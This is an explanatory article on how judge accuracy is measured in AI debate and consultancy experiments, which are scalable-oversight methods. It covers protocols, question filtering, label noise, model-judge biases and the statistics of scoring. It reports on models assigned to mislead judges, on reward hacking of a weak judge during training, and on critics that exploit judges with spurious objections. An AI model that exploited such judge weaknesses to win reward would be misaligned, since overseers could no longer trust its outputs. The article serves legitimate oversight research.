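# Judge accuracy as the measure of debate and consultancy over a fixed number of rounds

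## What a debate or consultancy experiment measures

Debate and consultancy are ways to get a reliable answer from experts whose work the questioner cannot check. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer, usually while the judge asks questions. The judge then chooses an answer. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice matches the correct answer, which the experimenter already knows. AI safety researchers use it to estimate whether people or weaker AI models could supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight.

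The problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works only as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how much a person can still help. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and can judge others on sight without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, and the same problem recurs with every objection to an objection. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters in this position will train a model merely to sound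 truthful.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two AI systems respond to each other's objections and a human judges. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

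"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali looks better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports beforehand. The exchange is short enough for a person to read because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what could be said about either place.

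The scheme depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the claim holds, developers could train a model by self-play, setting it against copies of itself, until it reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. They hypothesized that at every such equilibrium both sides would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. A user could then ask the trained model a question and take its opening answer without running a debate.

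The 2018 paper contains one small experiment, the first test of debate, which used judge accuracy as its measure. The judge was an image classifier that classified handwritten digits from a few pixels chosen by the competing systems. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### One question through three protocols

Later experimenters changed the game to make it easier to score. In the 2018 version, the two sides choose their own answers, which may be the same, and the judge names a winner. In most experiments since, the experimenter supplies two candidate answers, one correct, gives each expert one to defend, and asks the judge to choose an answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) described the format that several later groups adopted, which they say was inspired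 by the 2018 game but works differently.

This invented question resembles those in QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The experts have read a story about Ines, the pilot of a cargo ship, who turns back for port two days into a voyage. The judge has not read the story and must decide why she turns back. Answer A is that she has found signs of a stowaway, and answer B is that her fuel gauge is faulty. The dataset labels A as correct.

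In debate, the experimenter assigns A to one expert and B to the other. In the first round they write at the same time, so neither sees the other's text. The expert for A quotes a passage in which Ines counts the ration packs and comes up one short, and the expert for B quotes her hammering on the gauge. Each then reads the other's opening and writes again. The expert for A objects that the gauge scene comes a day after the ship has turned round, while the expert for B quotes the first mate, who blames the missing ration on a miscount. In the third round, the expert for A quotes a radio message in which Ines asks for guards at the dock, and the expert for B replies that any unscheduled return would bring guards out. The exchange stops there because the experimenter set the number of rounds at three in advance. The judge reads the transcript and selects A, which matches the label, so the question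 counts as 1. It would have counted as 0 if the judge had selected B. If the judge's selection matches the label on 150 of 200 questions, judge accuracy is 75%.

In interactive debate, the judge may also write a question or comment after each round, which both experts see. For example, the judge could ask after the first round whether the gauge scene comes before or after the turn, which would raise the issue of chronology even if the expert for A has overlooked it.

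In consultancy, there is no second expert to challenge the first. Suppose the experimenter assigns the expert B, the wrong answer. The expert quotes the gauge scene, the judge asks when it happens, and the expert answers vaguely and quotes another line about fuel. After three rounds, the judge must choose between A and B, knowing that the expert may be defending the wrong answer. This is assigned consultancy, in which the expert defends the correct answer in half the cases. Michael and colleagues, who introduced it, chose the side at random, while Khan and colleagues ran each question twice, once for each answer, and averaged the results. A judge who always believed the expert would be wrong in one run and right in the other, and so would score exactly 50%. In open consultancy, the expert defends the answer it would choose itself, so an expert that had understood the story would argue for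 A.

Fixing the number of rounds is a convention. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop and applied a small penalty for each further round, so their accuracy figures come from sessions of varying length.

Some recent experiments don't use assigned answers. In the proposer-critic format of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one expert writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules the solution correct or incorrect. An automatic check of the solution supplies the label.

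"Debate" is also the usual name for a different technique, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and decide by majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish the two, and comparisons of published figures should too. The voting technique has no less-informed judge, so its accuracy measures how well the group does the task, not whether an outsider could tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) offers a mathematical analysis of why such groups improve in early rounds and can later decline. The models read increasingly similar text, so their answers become correlated and the vote pools fewer independent opinions. Judged debate occasionally involves votes too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of judges vote on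 the debates they had read, but the experts had no vote.

### A correct answer that only the experimenter may know

The experimenter needs a label, meaning a known correct answer, for each question in order to assign one expert the true side and the other the false one, and to check whether the judge chose correctly. But people would want to use debate on questions that nobody can yet answer reliably. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use mathematics problems with checkable answers and withhold those answers from debate training. They acknowledge that anyone who had such labels in practice would use them instead of a judge. Labelled questions stand in for unlabelled ones, and an experiment that uses only labelled questions cannot show that the judge's accuracy carries over.

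Experimenters can also train the judge on labelled questions, whose true answers they know. Anthropic (2023), in a progress update on its debate research, described a judge who trains extensively on such questions with a fixed population of debaters. The accuracy measured in this set-up is that of a practised judge, and a newcomer might do worse.

The judge must not know the answer beforehand, or the score will reflect their prior knowledge. Michael and colleagues therefore used fictional stories and asked judges for their probabilities before any argument began. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%. No participant judged more than one question about the same story. The experimenters also showed judges each pair of speeches only once both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and a judge could have used the delay as a clue.

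Judges' accuracy after a debate partly reflects their accuracy before it, as results from Carro and colleagues show. They used Claude Opus 4.5 for both experts, with three turns each, on claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, and recorded each judge's choice before and after the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and that of one model judge, GPT-5.2, rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. The people gained about three times as many percentage points as the model, which a comparison of final accuracy alone would miss. The human judges were not a random sample of the public, because Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

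### Help to the judge, or a signal for training

Suppose a judge scores 60% alone and 80% after reading debates. The simplest interpretation is that debate helped the judge, which is all that someone who plans to read AI-written arguments before making a decision needs to know. The 2018 proposal, however, was to use debate to train models, and the users of those models would never see a debate. In training, the judge's verdict is the reward, and the judge's accuracy is a proxy for how good a model that reward would produce.

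The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues are an example of the second use. A model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the same model, prompted as a critic, attacks it. A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. Training then adjusts the model to earn more reward in both roles.

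A judge who is right 80% of the time may be accurate enough for the first purpose but far too inaccurate for the second. If the judge's mistakes are random, they add noise to the reward, but correct answers still earn more on average. If the mistakes have a common cause, such as a confident tone, training will steer the model towards it, and a judge who was wrong on 20% of the original arguments will be wrong on many more of the new ones. Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues trained the model without a critic. Its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions and the judge's ability to tell right from wrong declined. With a critic, the judge could tell right from wrong for much longer.

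Judge accuracy can also fall while the model's solutions improve. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, on an easier set of problems, in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, therefore separates debate as an evaluation protocol from debate as a reward signal. When debate is used as a reward signal, the group's final measure is the accuracy of the model's own proposals after optimisation, which judge accuracy can only approximate.

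### Prompted and trained experts

According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have been trained to convergence on the judge's signal. In most experiments, including that paper's, the experimenter instead prompts an already trained model to defend an assigned answer and treats the judge's accuracy as a proxy for what it would be after such training.

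A prompted model may argue poorly for a false answer. Developers fine-tune chat models for honesty, among other qualities, and Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could hamper whichever expert has the false answer. In 2026, Carro and colleagues still thought it necessary to make each expert reason consistently with its side, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

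Experiments in 2023 already showed how much the expert's skill matters. Michael and colleagues measured judge accuracy of 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy with human experts, most of them from New York University's debate team. With GPT-4 as the expert, the difference between the protocols disappeared. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving or arguing, or that their prompts had failed to elicit those abilities.

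Some experimenters select for more persuasive arguments without training the models. Khan and colleagues sampled up to sixteen arguments and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive, a method known as best-of-N. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned debaters with a method that learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs. Kenton and colleagues (2026) went further, using reinforcement learning that updates all of the model's parameters. Judge accuracy measured with prompted models could be higher or lower than it would be after such training, which might teach the honest expert better rebuttals or teach the dishonest one the judge's weaknesses.

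Whoever runs a debate or consultancy experiment chooses how to turn the judge's selections into a score, how many rounds to allow, and how hard the experts must try to mislead the judge. Each choice can change the reported accuracy even if the judge and the questions stay the same.

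## Choosing the questions and the judge

The questions and the judge matter at least as much as those choices. Many published accuracy figures come from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that the invented question about Ines imitates. Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct. Some annotators had only 45 seconds with the text, while others had as long as they liked. The HARD subset consists of the questions that most annotators with the 45-second limit got wrong.

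Michael and colleagues took questions from the HARD subset and kept those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Khan and colleagues did the same, but also required those readers to have rated the answer unambiguous. The story probably contains the answer if unhurried readers all succeed, while failure by hurried readers suggests that skimming the story or guessing sensibly is probably not enough. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that a reader could settle from one or two sentences, because a single quotation from the honest debater might have ended the argument.

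Keeping only questions on which several careful readers agree favours the expert arguing for the correct answer, who can always look for the passages that convinced those readers. It also excludes questions on which careful readers disagree, and people will want help with those too.

The experimenter then has to cut four answers to two. Michael et al. and Khan et al. paired the correct answer with the "best distractor", the wrong answer that annotators working without a time limit most often picked as the most tempting. Kenton et al. (2024) chose the wrong answer at random. Suppose the question about Ines had also offered the answer that she was homesick, and nothing in the story hinted at it. An expert assigned that answer would have had almost nothing to quote, and judge accuracy would have risen without any improvement in the protocol. Scores on QuALITY from the two kinds of experiment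 are therefore not directly comparable.

### Quotations that the judge can trust

A judge who cannot read the story cannot tell whether a quotation from it is real. Khan and colleagues had their experts put quotations between markers, and a program labelled each one verified if its exact words appeared in the story and unverified if they did not. The experimenters told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and allowed each debater up to 250 characters of them per turn. Their judges saw on average only 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy.

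Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to set-ups in which experts can supply verified evidence. Without it, an expert arguing for the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was true, and the judge would have no way of finding out. But the program checks only that the quoted words occur in the text. In the invented debate about Ines, every quotation about the fuel gauge is genuine. The judge still has to learn, without the program's help, that the gauge scene comes too late to explain why she turned back.

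Quotations seem to matter more in consultancy, where no opponent can object. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants used 402 of the 500 characters available in each round for new quotations, while pairs of debaters used 362. They suspect that consultants have to rely on evidence because their bare assertions carry little weight, whereas a debater's assertion gains weight if the opponent fails to refute it.

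Tasks other than reading comprehension may have no text to search. Khan and colleagues suggest that experts might need simulators in debates about mathematics and experimental data in debates about physics. They add that some of a strong model's knowledge comes from its training and is hard to cite or verify with any tool.

### Wrong labels and the highest possible score

Some bad questions get through this filtering. After each debate, Michael and colleagues showed the debaters the official answer and asked them to rate it from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). The debaters, who had read the story, gave it a 3 (arguable) in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1%, and a 1 in 2%. They therefore considered about one question in eight arguable or mislabelled. Michael and colleagues assumed that each arguable label had an even chance of being right, and estimated that a judge could score at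 most about 92.5%. Judges of human debate scored 84%, which is 8.5 points below that ceiling and 16 points below a perfect score.

A short calculation shows what bad labels do to a comparison. Let *a* be the share of two-answer questions on which the judge finds the truly correct answer, and let *m* be the share of questions with the wrong label. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelling mistakes, measured accuracy is

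*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*m*.

The first term covers questions on which the judge and the label are both right. The second covers those on which both are wrong, so the judge gets credit for a mistake. A perfect judge scores 1 − *m*, and a judge who tosses a coin scores 50% whatever *m* is. The measured difference between two protocols is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*m*. If *m* were 7.5%, a true advantage of ten points would appear as 8.5 points, and the experimenter would need more questions to detect it.

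The ceiling of 92.5% may be too low. Michael and colleagues told all participants how the dataset was made and asked judges to choose the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. A participant who disagreed with that answer could still guess that the writer had intended it. This instruction makes the score easier to interpret but the task less realistic. When a real user asks an ambiguous question, the right reading depends on the user's situation and reasons for asking, and there is no separate question writer whose intent a judge could guess.

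Khan and colleagues estimated the limit differently, by letting a model judge read the whole story. The judge scored 92.5%, which happens to match the earlier estimate but also reflects the model's reading mistakes.

### A hidden text or a more capable expert

Hiding the story creates an information gap, where the experts can read something the judge can't. The judge can still be as capable as the experts. Khan and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4-Turbo for both roles. People who supervise very capable systems may instead face a capability gap, where everyone has the same material but the expert reasons about it better. A verified quotation does little to help a judge who has already read the text and failed to understand it.

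Kenton and colleagues tested both gaps in nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The three tasks with an information gap were QuALITY, BoolQ (whose short articles the judge may not need) and a version of GPQA (very difficult science questions) with an article explaining the answer. The five text tasks with no hidden article were MMLU (college-level questions on many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions picked to test truthfulness), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems), GSM8KQA (mathematics) and GPQA without the article. The ninth task, MMMU, used college-level questions with images that judge and experts could all see. An experimenter can use the two versions of GPQA to change the kind of gap without changing the source of the questions.

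Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the expert, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. On tasks with a hidden article, debate raised the accuracy of every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, above its unaided score. On the five text tasks with no hidden article, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no reliable change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging experts no more capable than itself. If they are right, a test of debate across a capability gap needs a judge that is weaker than the experts but can still follow their arguments.

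The size of a capability gap is hard to measure. Carro and colleagues relied on benchmark leaderboards, where their expert, Claude Opus 4.5, ranked above all the model judges. They concede that the gap was narrow for the commercial models and that this may explain some of the weak results. An expert that ranks higher on general benchmarks also may not know more about the claim in dispute. When the expert's advantage is instead a text hidden from the judge, the experimenter knows exactly what the judge is missing.

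### Questions that a model judge already knows

A model judge may have been trained on the hidden text. QuALITY's science-fiction stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. This is harmless when GPT-4 is the expert, because experts receive the story anyway, but a GPT-4 judge might answer from memory, a problem known as contamination.

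Khan and colleagues tested for memorization by giving the judge only the question and the two answers. Model judges scored 48%, about chance, so they could not recall the answers from the question alone. The test is not conclusive, because a passage quoted by an expert might still prompt a model to recall more of the story than the question does. Each new judge also needs its own test, because newer models may have been trained on more text, including published discussions of the dataset. People scored 60% unaided, which suggests that the wording of the answers gave them some clues.

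Prior knowledge is harder to exclude from factual questions. Carro and colleagues chose little-known developments, but five commercial models still picked the true claim between 85% and 93% of the time before any debate. Carro and colleagues attribute this to training data. New questions about unpublished texts would avoid the problem, but someone would have to write them and check the labels.

### The biases of model judges

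Kenton and colleagues used model judges instead of people because models are cheap and fast. The experiments took about five million model calls. Khan and colleagues found that the model judges they tested in 2024 were strongly biased by an answer's position in the transcript and an argument's length. They had each debate judged with the answers in both orders to counter the position bias, and set strict word limits to counter the length bias.

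Kenton and colleagues also found position bias, which was often stronger in debate than in other protocols. Part of a difference in accuracy between protocols may therefore come from how the judge handles two competing texts rather than from how much the arguments help.

A judge model may also be biased toward text from its own family. Kenton and colleagues speculate that this is why Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its general ability would suggest. Such a bias should largely cancel out when two copies of the same model debate each other, but it could distort a tournament between models from different developers.

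More elaborate prompting did not make the judges better. When Kenton and colleagues asked them to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy fell or showed no significant change, perhaps because a weak judge's own reasoning displaced the better reasoning in the transcript. Adding six worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. These results come from 2024 models and may not hold for newer ones trained to reason at length. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning trains models to answer questions but gives them little practice in judging arguments. If so, low accuracy may be due more to the judge's lack of training than to a poor protocol.

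### People who begin with an opinion

People vary as judges too. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment judged 36 debates in total and were right in all of them. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. They avoided selecting on correct answers because that would have used the labels to tune the judge. Even so, their reported accuracy is for a trained and selected group.

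Such judges can be overconfident or underconfident. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right more often after debates than their stated confidence implied.

Both groups of experimenters used fiction, so their judges had little reason to hold an opinion in advance. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges who already held opinions, so they recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. The judges assessed claims that scientific articles could confirm or refute, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Someone who believes firmly in masks could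 easily get this claim wrong. Each judge answered before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The experts could cite web pages, some reliable and others misleading.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The judges' beliefs made more difference in consultancy, where mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9% and sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. After debate, mainstream judges were at 71.1% and sceptics at 69.0%. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point advantage of debate over consultancy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

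The judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then invited back 51 of the 68 for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This weakens the comparison, because the debate judges were more practised and possibly more careful. Their accuracy before each session was only slightly higher, which suggests they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

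Rahman and colleagues also had models judge the same claims as the human judges, under the same protocols. After debates, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.8%, almost exactly the human figure, but it reached the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree in 58% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated, so GPT-4o's verdicts resembled the human judges' only modestly.

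The experimenters then gave GPT-4o personas with the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the experts also knew the persona, but its agreement with people after debates stayed about the same, at 66.1%. Experimenters who want to know which arguments mislead people can't rely on a model that only matches people's average accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues used only model judges for claims about climate change, so their results on that topic provide no evidence about people with strong views on the climate. Across both topics, GPT-4o's accuracy after a debate depended partly on whether the expert for the true side spoke first.

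### People and models on the same debates

Carro and colleagues used newer models to compare the two kinds of judge. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, ten on each of ten topics, and split 507 people across five conditions, with each person judging one debate or consultancy. The false beliefs some of them held beforehand were general, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for the people and for some of the models, which here had no instructions about what to believe.

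| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

If the experimenters had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemma-3-4B as judges, they would have seen no benefit from debate and perhaps some harm. Human judges did benefit from debate, while consultancy left their accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group began ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be recovery from an unluckily low start. The claims also came from the experimenters, and no specialist checked them.

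The commercial models knew most of the answers beforehand and were still far ahead of the people at the end, so the table doesn't show that people evaluate arguments better than models do. But in the hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues, people outscored model judges in every protocol. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief.

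To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into the models' standing instructions. Given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true claim 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate thus moved the model further towards its starting belief, whereas among people it corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. Other models behaved differently, with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving from 3.5% to 20.2% when given a false belief.

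The instructions may explain some of this. The model was supposed to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to abandon that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been unconvinced, or it may have given priority to the first instruction. An assigned belief is therefore a doubtful substitute for a person's real one.

Adding judges or letting them discuss a debate does not always improve accuracy. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because copies in the minority tended to give in even when they were right. Discussion improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different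 models, each with its own persona. The experiment does not separate the effect of using different models from that of the personas.

### Judges who expect the expert to be right

In most of the experiments so far, judges had good reason to be suspicious, since the expert or one of the two experts was defending a wrong answer. People who oversee a deployed system are more likely to believe it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position. They gave 192 participants four two-answer questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they wished, and answered again. They knew the model was correct most of the time but not always. The experimenters had picked the questions so that its direct answer was right on three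 of the four.

Participants scored 55% alone and 71% with the model's help. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted its direct answer every time, so questioning the model left them slightly worse off, even though Recchia and colleagues had suggested ways to cross-examine it.

Half the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each answer, in effect a one-round debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, but the preregistered test found no reliable benefit. An exploratory analysis found a benefit on the questions that the model had answered wrongly. Participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer, which raises accuracy when that answer is wrong and lowers it when it is right. Their stated probabilities were also further from the truth, on average, than those of the other participants.

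In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's long answers by researching them online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones.

A judge's belief that an expert is usually right can affect the verdict as much as the arguments do. Experiments that assign the expert the wrong answer half the time remove most of the reason for that belief. A model can stand in for people who hold it only if an expert's reputation sways the model about as much as it sways them. An experimenter could test this by telling people and models the same thing about how often the expert has been right, then comparing how far each group moves towards the expert's answers.

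## Computing accuracy from the judge's selections

Judge accuracy is the share of questions for which the judge's selection matches the label, computed after the last session. The same judge's accuracy can vary with which experts the experimenter pairs, which sides the experts defend, and the order in which the judge sees the answers.

### Who argues for which answer

For debate, Khan and colleagues compute accuracy only from matches between copies of one model. They write a match as (*D*₁, *D*₂, *J*), where expert *D*₁ defends the first answer, *D*₂ defends the second, and *J* is the judge. If α stands for the share of correct selections in a match, the accuracy of debate with expert *D* is

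α(*D*, *J*) = α(*D*, *D*, *J*).

Two copies of a model have the same skill, so a high score can't come from assigning the better debater to the correct answer. Suppose instead that a strong model debates a weak one, and the judge sides with the strong model on 95% of questions when that model defends the correct answer and on 45% when it defends the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is 95% in the first case and 55% in the second, and neither figure shows how the judge would do with evenly matched experts.

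Matches between different models help measure persuasiveness. An expert's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge selects its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have the two models swap sides, then average each model's two win rates. The calculation needs no labels, but it is pointless for two copies of one model, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other and the average is always about 50%.

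In consultancy one of the two seats is empty, and the formula averages over the two possible assignments:

α(*D*, *J*) = ½ [α(*D*, –, *J*) + α(–, *D*, *J*)].

The consultant argues each question twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Suppose the judge accepts the right answer on 90 of 100 questions and the wrong answer on 40 of the same 100. The judge is correct 90 times by accepting the right answer and 60 times by rejecting the wrong one, so accuracy is (90% + 60%)/2 = 75%. The consultant wins whenever the judge accepts its answer, so its win rate is (90% + 40%)/2 = 65%.

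More generally, if the judge accepts right answers at rate *r* and wrong answers at rate *w*, then

accuracy = ½ + (*r* − *w*)/2, and win rate = (*r* + *w*)/2.

If a consultant argues for right and wrong answers equally often, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the consultant's win rate is 65% and the judge's accuracy is 75%. A more persuasive consultant might raise the acceptance rates to 100% and 50%, which would increase its win rate to 75% but leave accuracy unchanged. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their consultant prompts for win rate rather than accuracy. They also did this because models defending a wrong answer often conceded, which raises accuracy without any improvement in the judging. Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Macro-F1 and the agent score difference help to separate them.

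People remember what they have read, so one person can't judge both versions of a question. In their human trials, Khan and colleagues drew the consultant's side at random for each session. They avoided giving every judge an exact half-and-half split, because a judge who had agreed with several consultants in a row might then expect the rest to be wrong. A random split is rarely even, so they computed judges' accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants and averaged the two. If the judge in the example met 30 right consultants and 20 wrong ones, they would be correct on 27 + 12 = 39 of 50 questions, or 78%. Averaging the two rates, 90% and 60%, brings the figure back to 75%.

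### The order of the answers

A judge's position bias inflates measured accuracy if the correct answer tends to appear in the favoured position. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 20% of questions regardless of what the experts say, and is right on 80% of the others. Accuracy is 20% + 64% = 84% if the correct answer always comes first, but 10% + 64% = 74% if it comes first half the time.

Judging each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did with model judges, removes the bonus. Their debater prompts did not mention the letters A and B or the opponent's name, so they could rearrange a finished transcript. Interactive debates do contain such references, so reversing the order requires a new debate.

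The alternative to judging both orders is to place the correct answer first or second at random and judge once. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues compared the two methods and found no significant difference in mean accuracy. Using both orders reduced the variance slightly, but they generated a fresh debate for the reversed order, so part of the reduction may come from the second debate rather than the second order. They concluded that randomising is enough, which halves the number of judgements. The earlier group had seen more need for swapping because, according to Kenton and colleagues, its single-order runs had always put the correct answer first.

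Randomising the answer order can leave a small question set lopsided. With 47 questions, the correct answer could plausibly come first 28 times, which would add about two points to the accuracy of the biased judge above. An experimenter can prevent this by putting the correct answer first on half the questions and choosing at random which half.

Judging both orders still identifies the questions where the order decides the verdict, which randomising cannot do. GPT-4-Turbo was on average less confident on these questions, but Khan and colleagues found cases in which it reversed its verdict after a swap and remained more than 98% confident.

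### Sampling error

Another set of questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The table applies the formula to an accuracy of 76% and three question counts from the literature. Khan and colleagues used 47 questions in their main human experiment and 400 in their larger runs with model judges. Kenton and colleagues used 128 from each dataset.

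| Questions | One standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 6.2 points | 64% to 88% |
| 128 | 3.8 points | 69% to 83% |
| 400 | 2.1 points | 72% to 80% |

Khan and colleagues report the 76% accuracy for model judges who read debates on the 47 questions. With so few questions, that figure is consistent with a judge who is wrong on more than a third of such questions or on only about an eighth. Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison on the 400 questions, and debate again beat consultancy with every model judge. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. More questions do not reduce variation from other causes, such as a change in the wording of the judge's prompt.

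### Comparing protocols on the same questions

The difference in accuracy between two protocols has a larger error than either score, unless the experimenter uses the same questions for both and compares the results question by question. Suppose a judge answers 128 questions both after debate and by direct answering, without an expert's help. The judge gets 82 right both times, 26 wrong both times, 15 right only after debate, and 5 right only by direct answering. Accuracy is 75.8% with debate and 68.0% without, a difference of 7.8 percentage points.

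If the two scores had come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.8² + 4.1²), or about 5.6 points, and the gap could easily be chance. McNemar's test, which is for paired results, sets aside the 108 questions on which the two conditions gave the same result, because they favour neither. The other 20 split 15 to 5. If debate made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to favour either condition, and a split at least this uneven would turn up about 4% of the time. The standard error of the paired difference is about 3.4 points, so pairing makes the comparison more precise without adding questions.

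Consultancy needs a slightly different test, such as a paired permutation test, because each question has two verdicts and can score 0, ½ or 1. For each question, the test randomly swaps or keeps the two protocols' scores. It then recomputes the overall difference, repeats the process thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Kenton and colleagues used permutation tests to compare protocols for each judge and type of task. They made many such comparisons, and if no protocol had any real advantage, about one in twenty would still fall below the usual 5% threshold. Their finding that debate helped GPT-3.5 on tasks with no hidden article (p = 0.037) is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned test.

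With human judges, results have to be paired by question across different people. Khan and colleagues rotated the assignments in a Latin square, so that different judges saw the same question under different protocols.

### Several verdicts on one question

Those human trials produced 953 judgements in the final test, but on only 47 questions. Each of the four protocols had about 238 judgements, or five per question. These carry less information than judgements on 238 different questions would. If the evidence for a correct answer is hard to quote, it will be hard to quote for all five judges, and their mistakes will coincide.

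The loss depends on how alike the verdicts are. For *n* verdicts in total, with *k* on each question and a correlation of ρ between any two verdicts on the same question, the equivalent number of independent verdicts is

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

If ρ were 0.3, the 238 judgements would give about as much precision as 108 independent ones. An experimenter can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the verdicts on each question and computing the standard error from those averages. Kenton and colleagues do this with the two answer orders, treating the pair as one observation per question.

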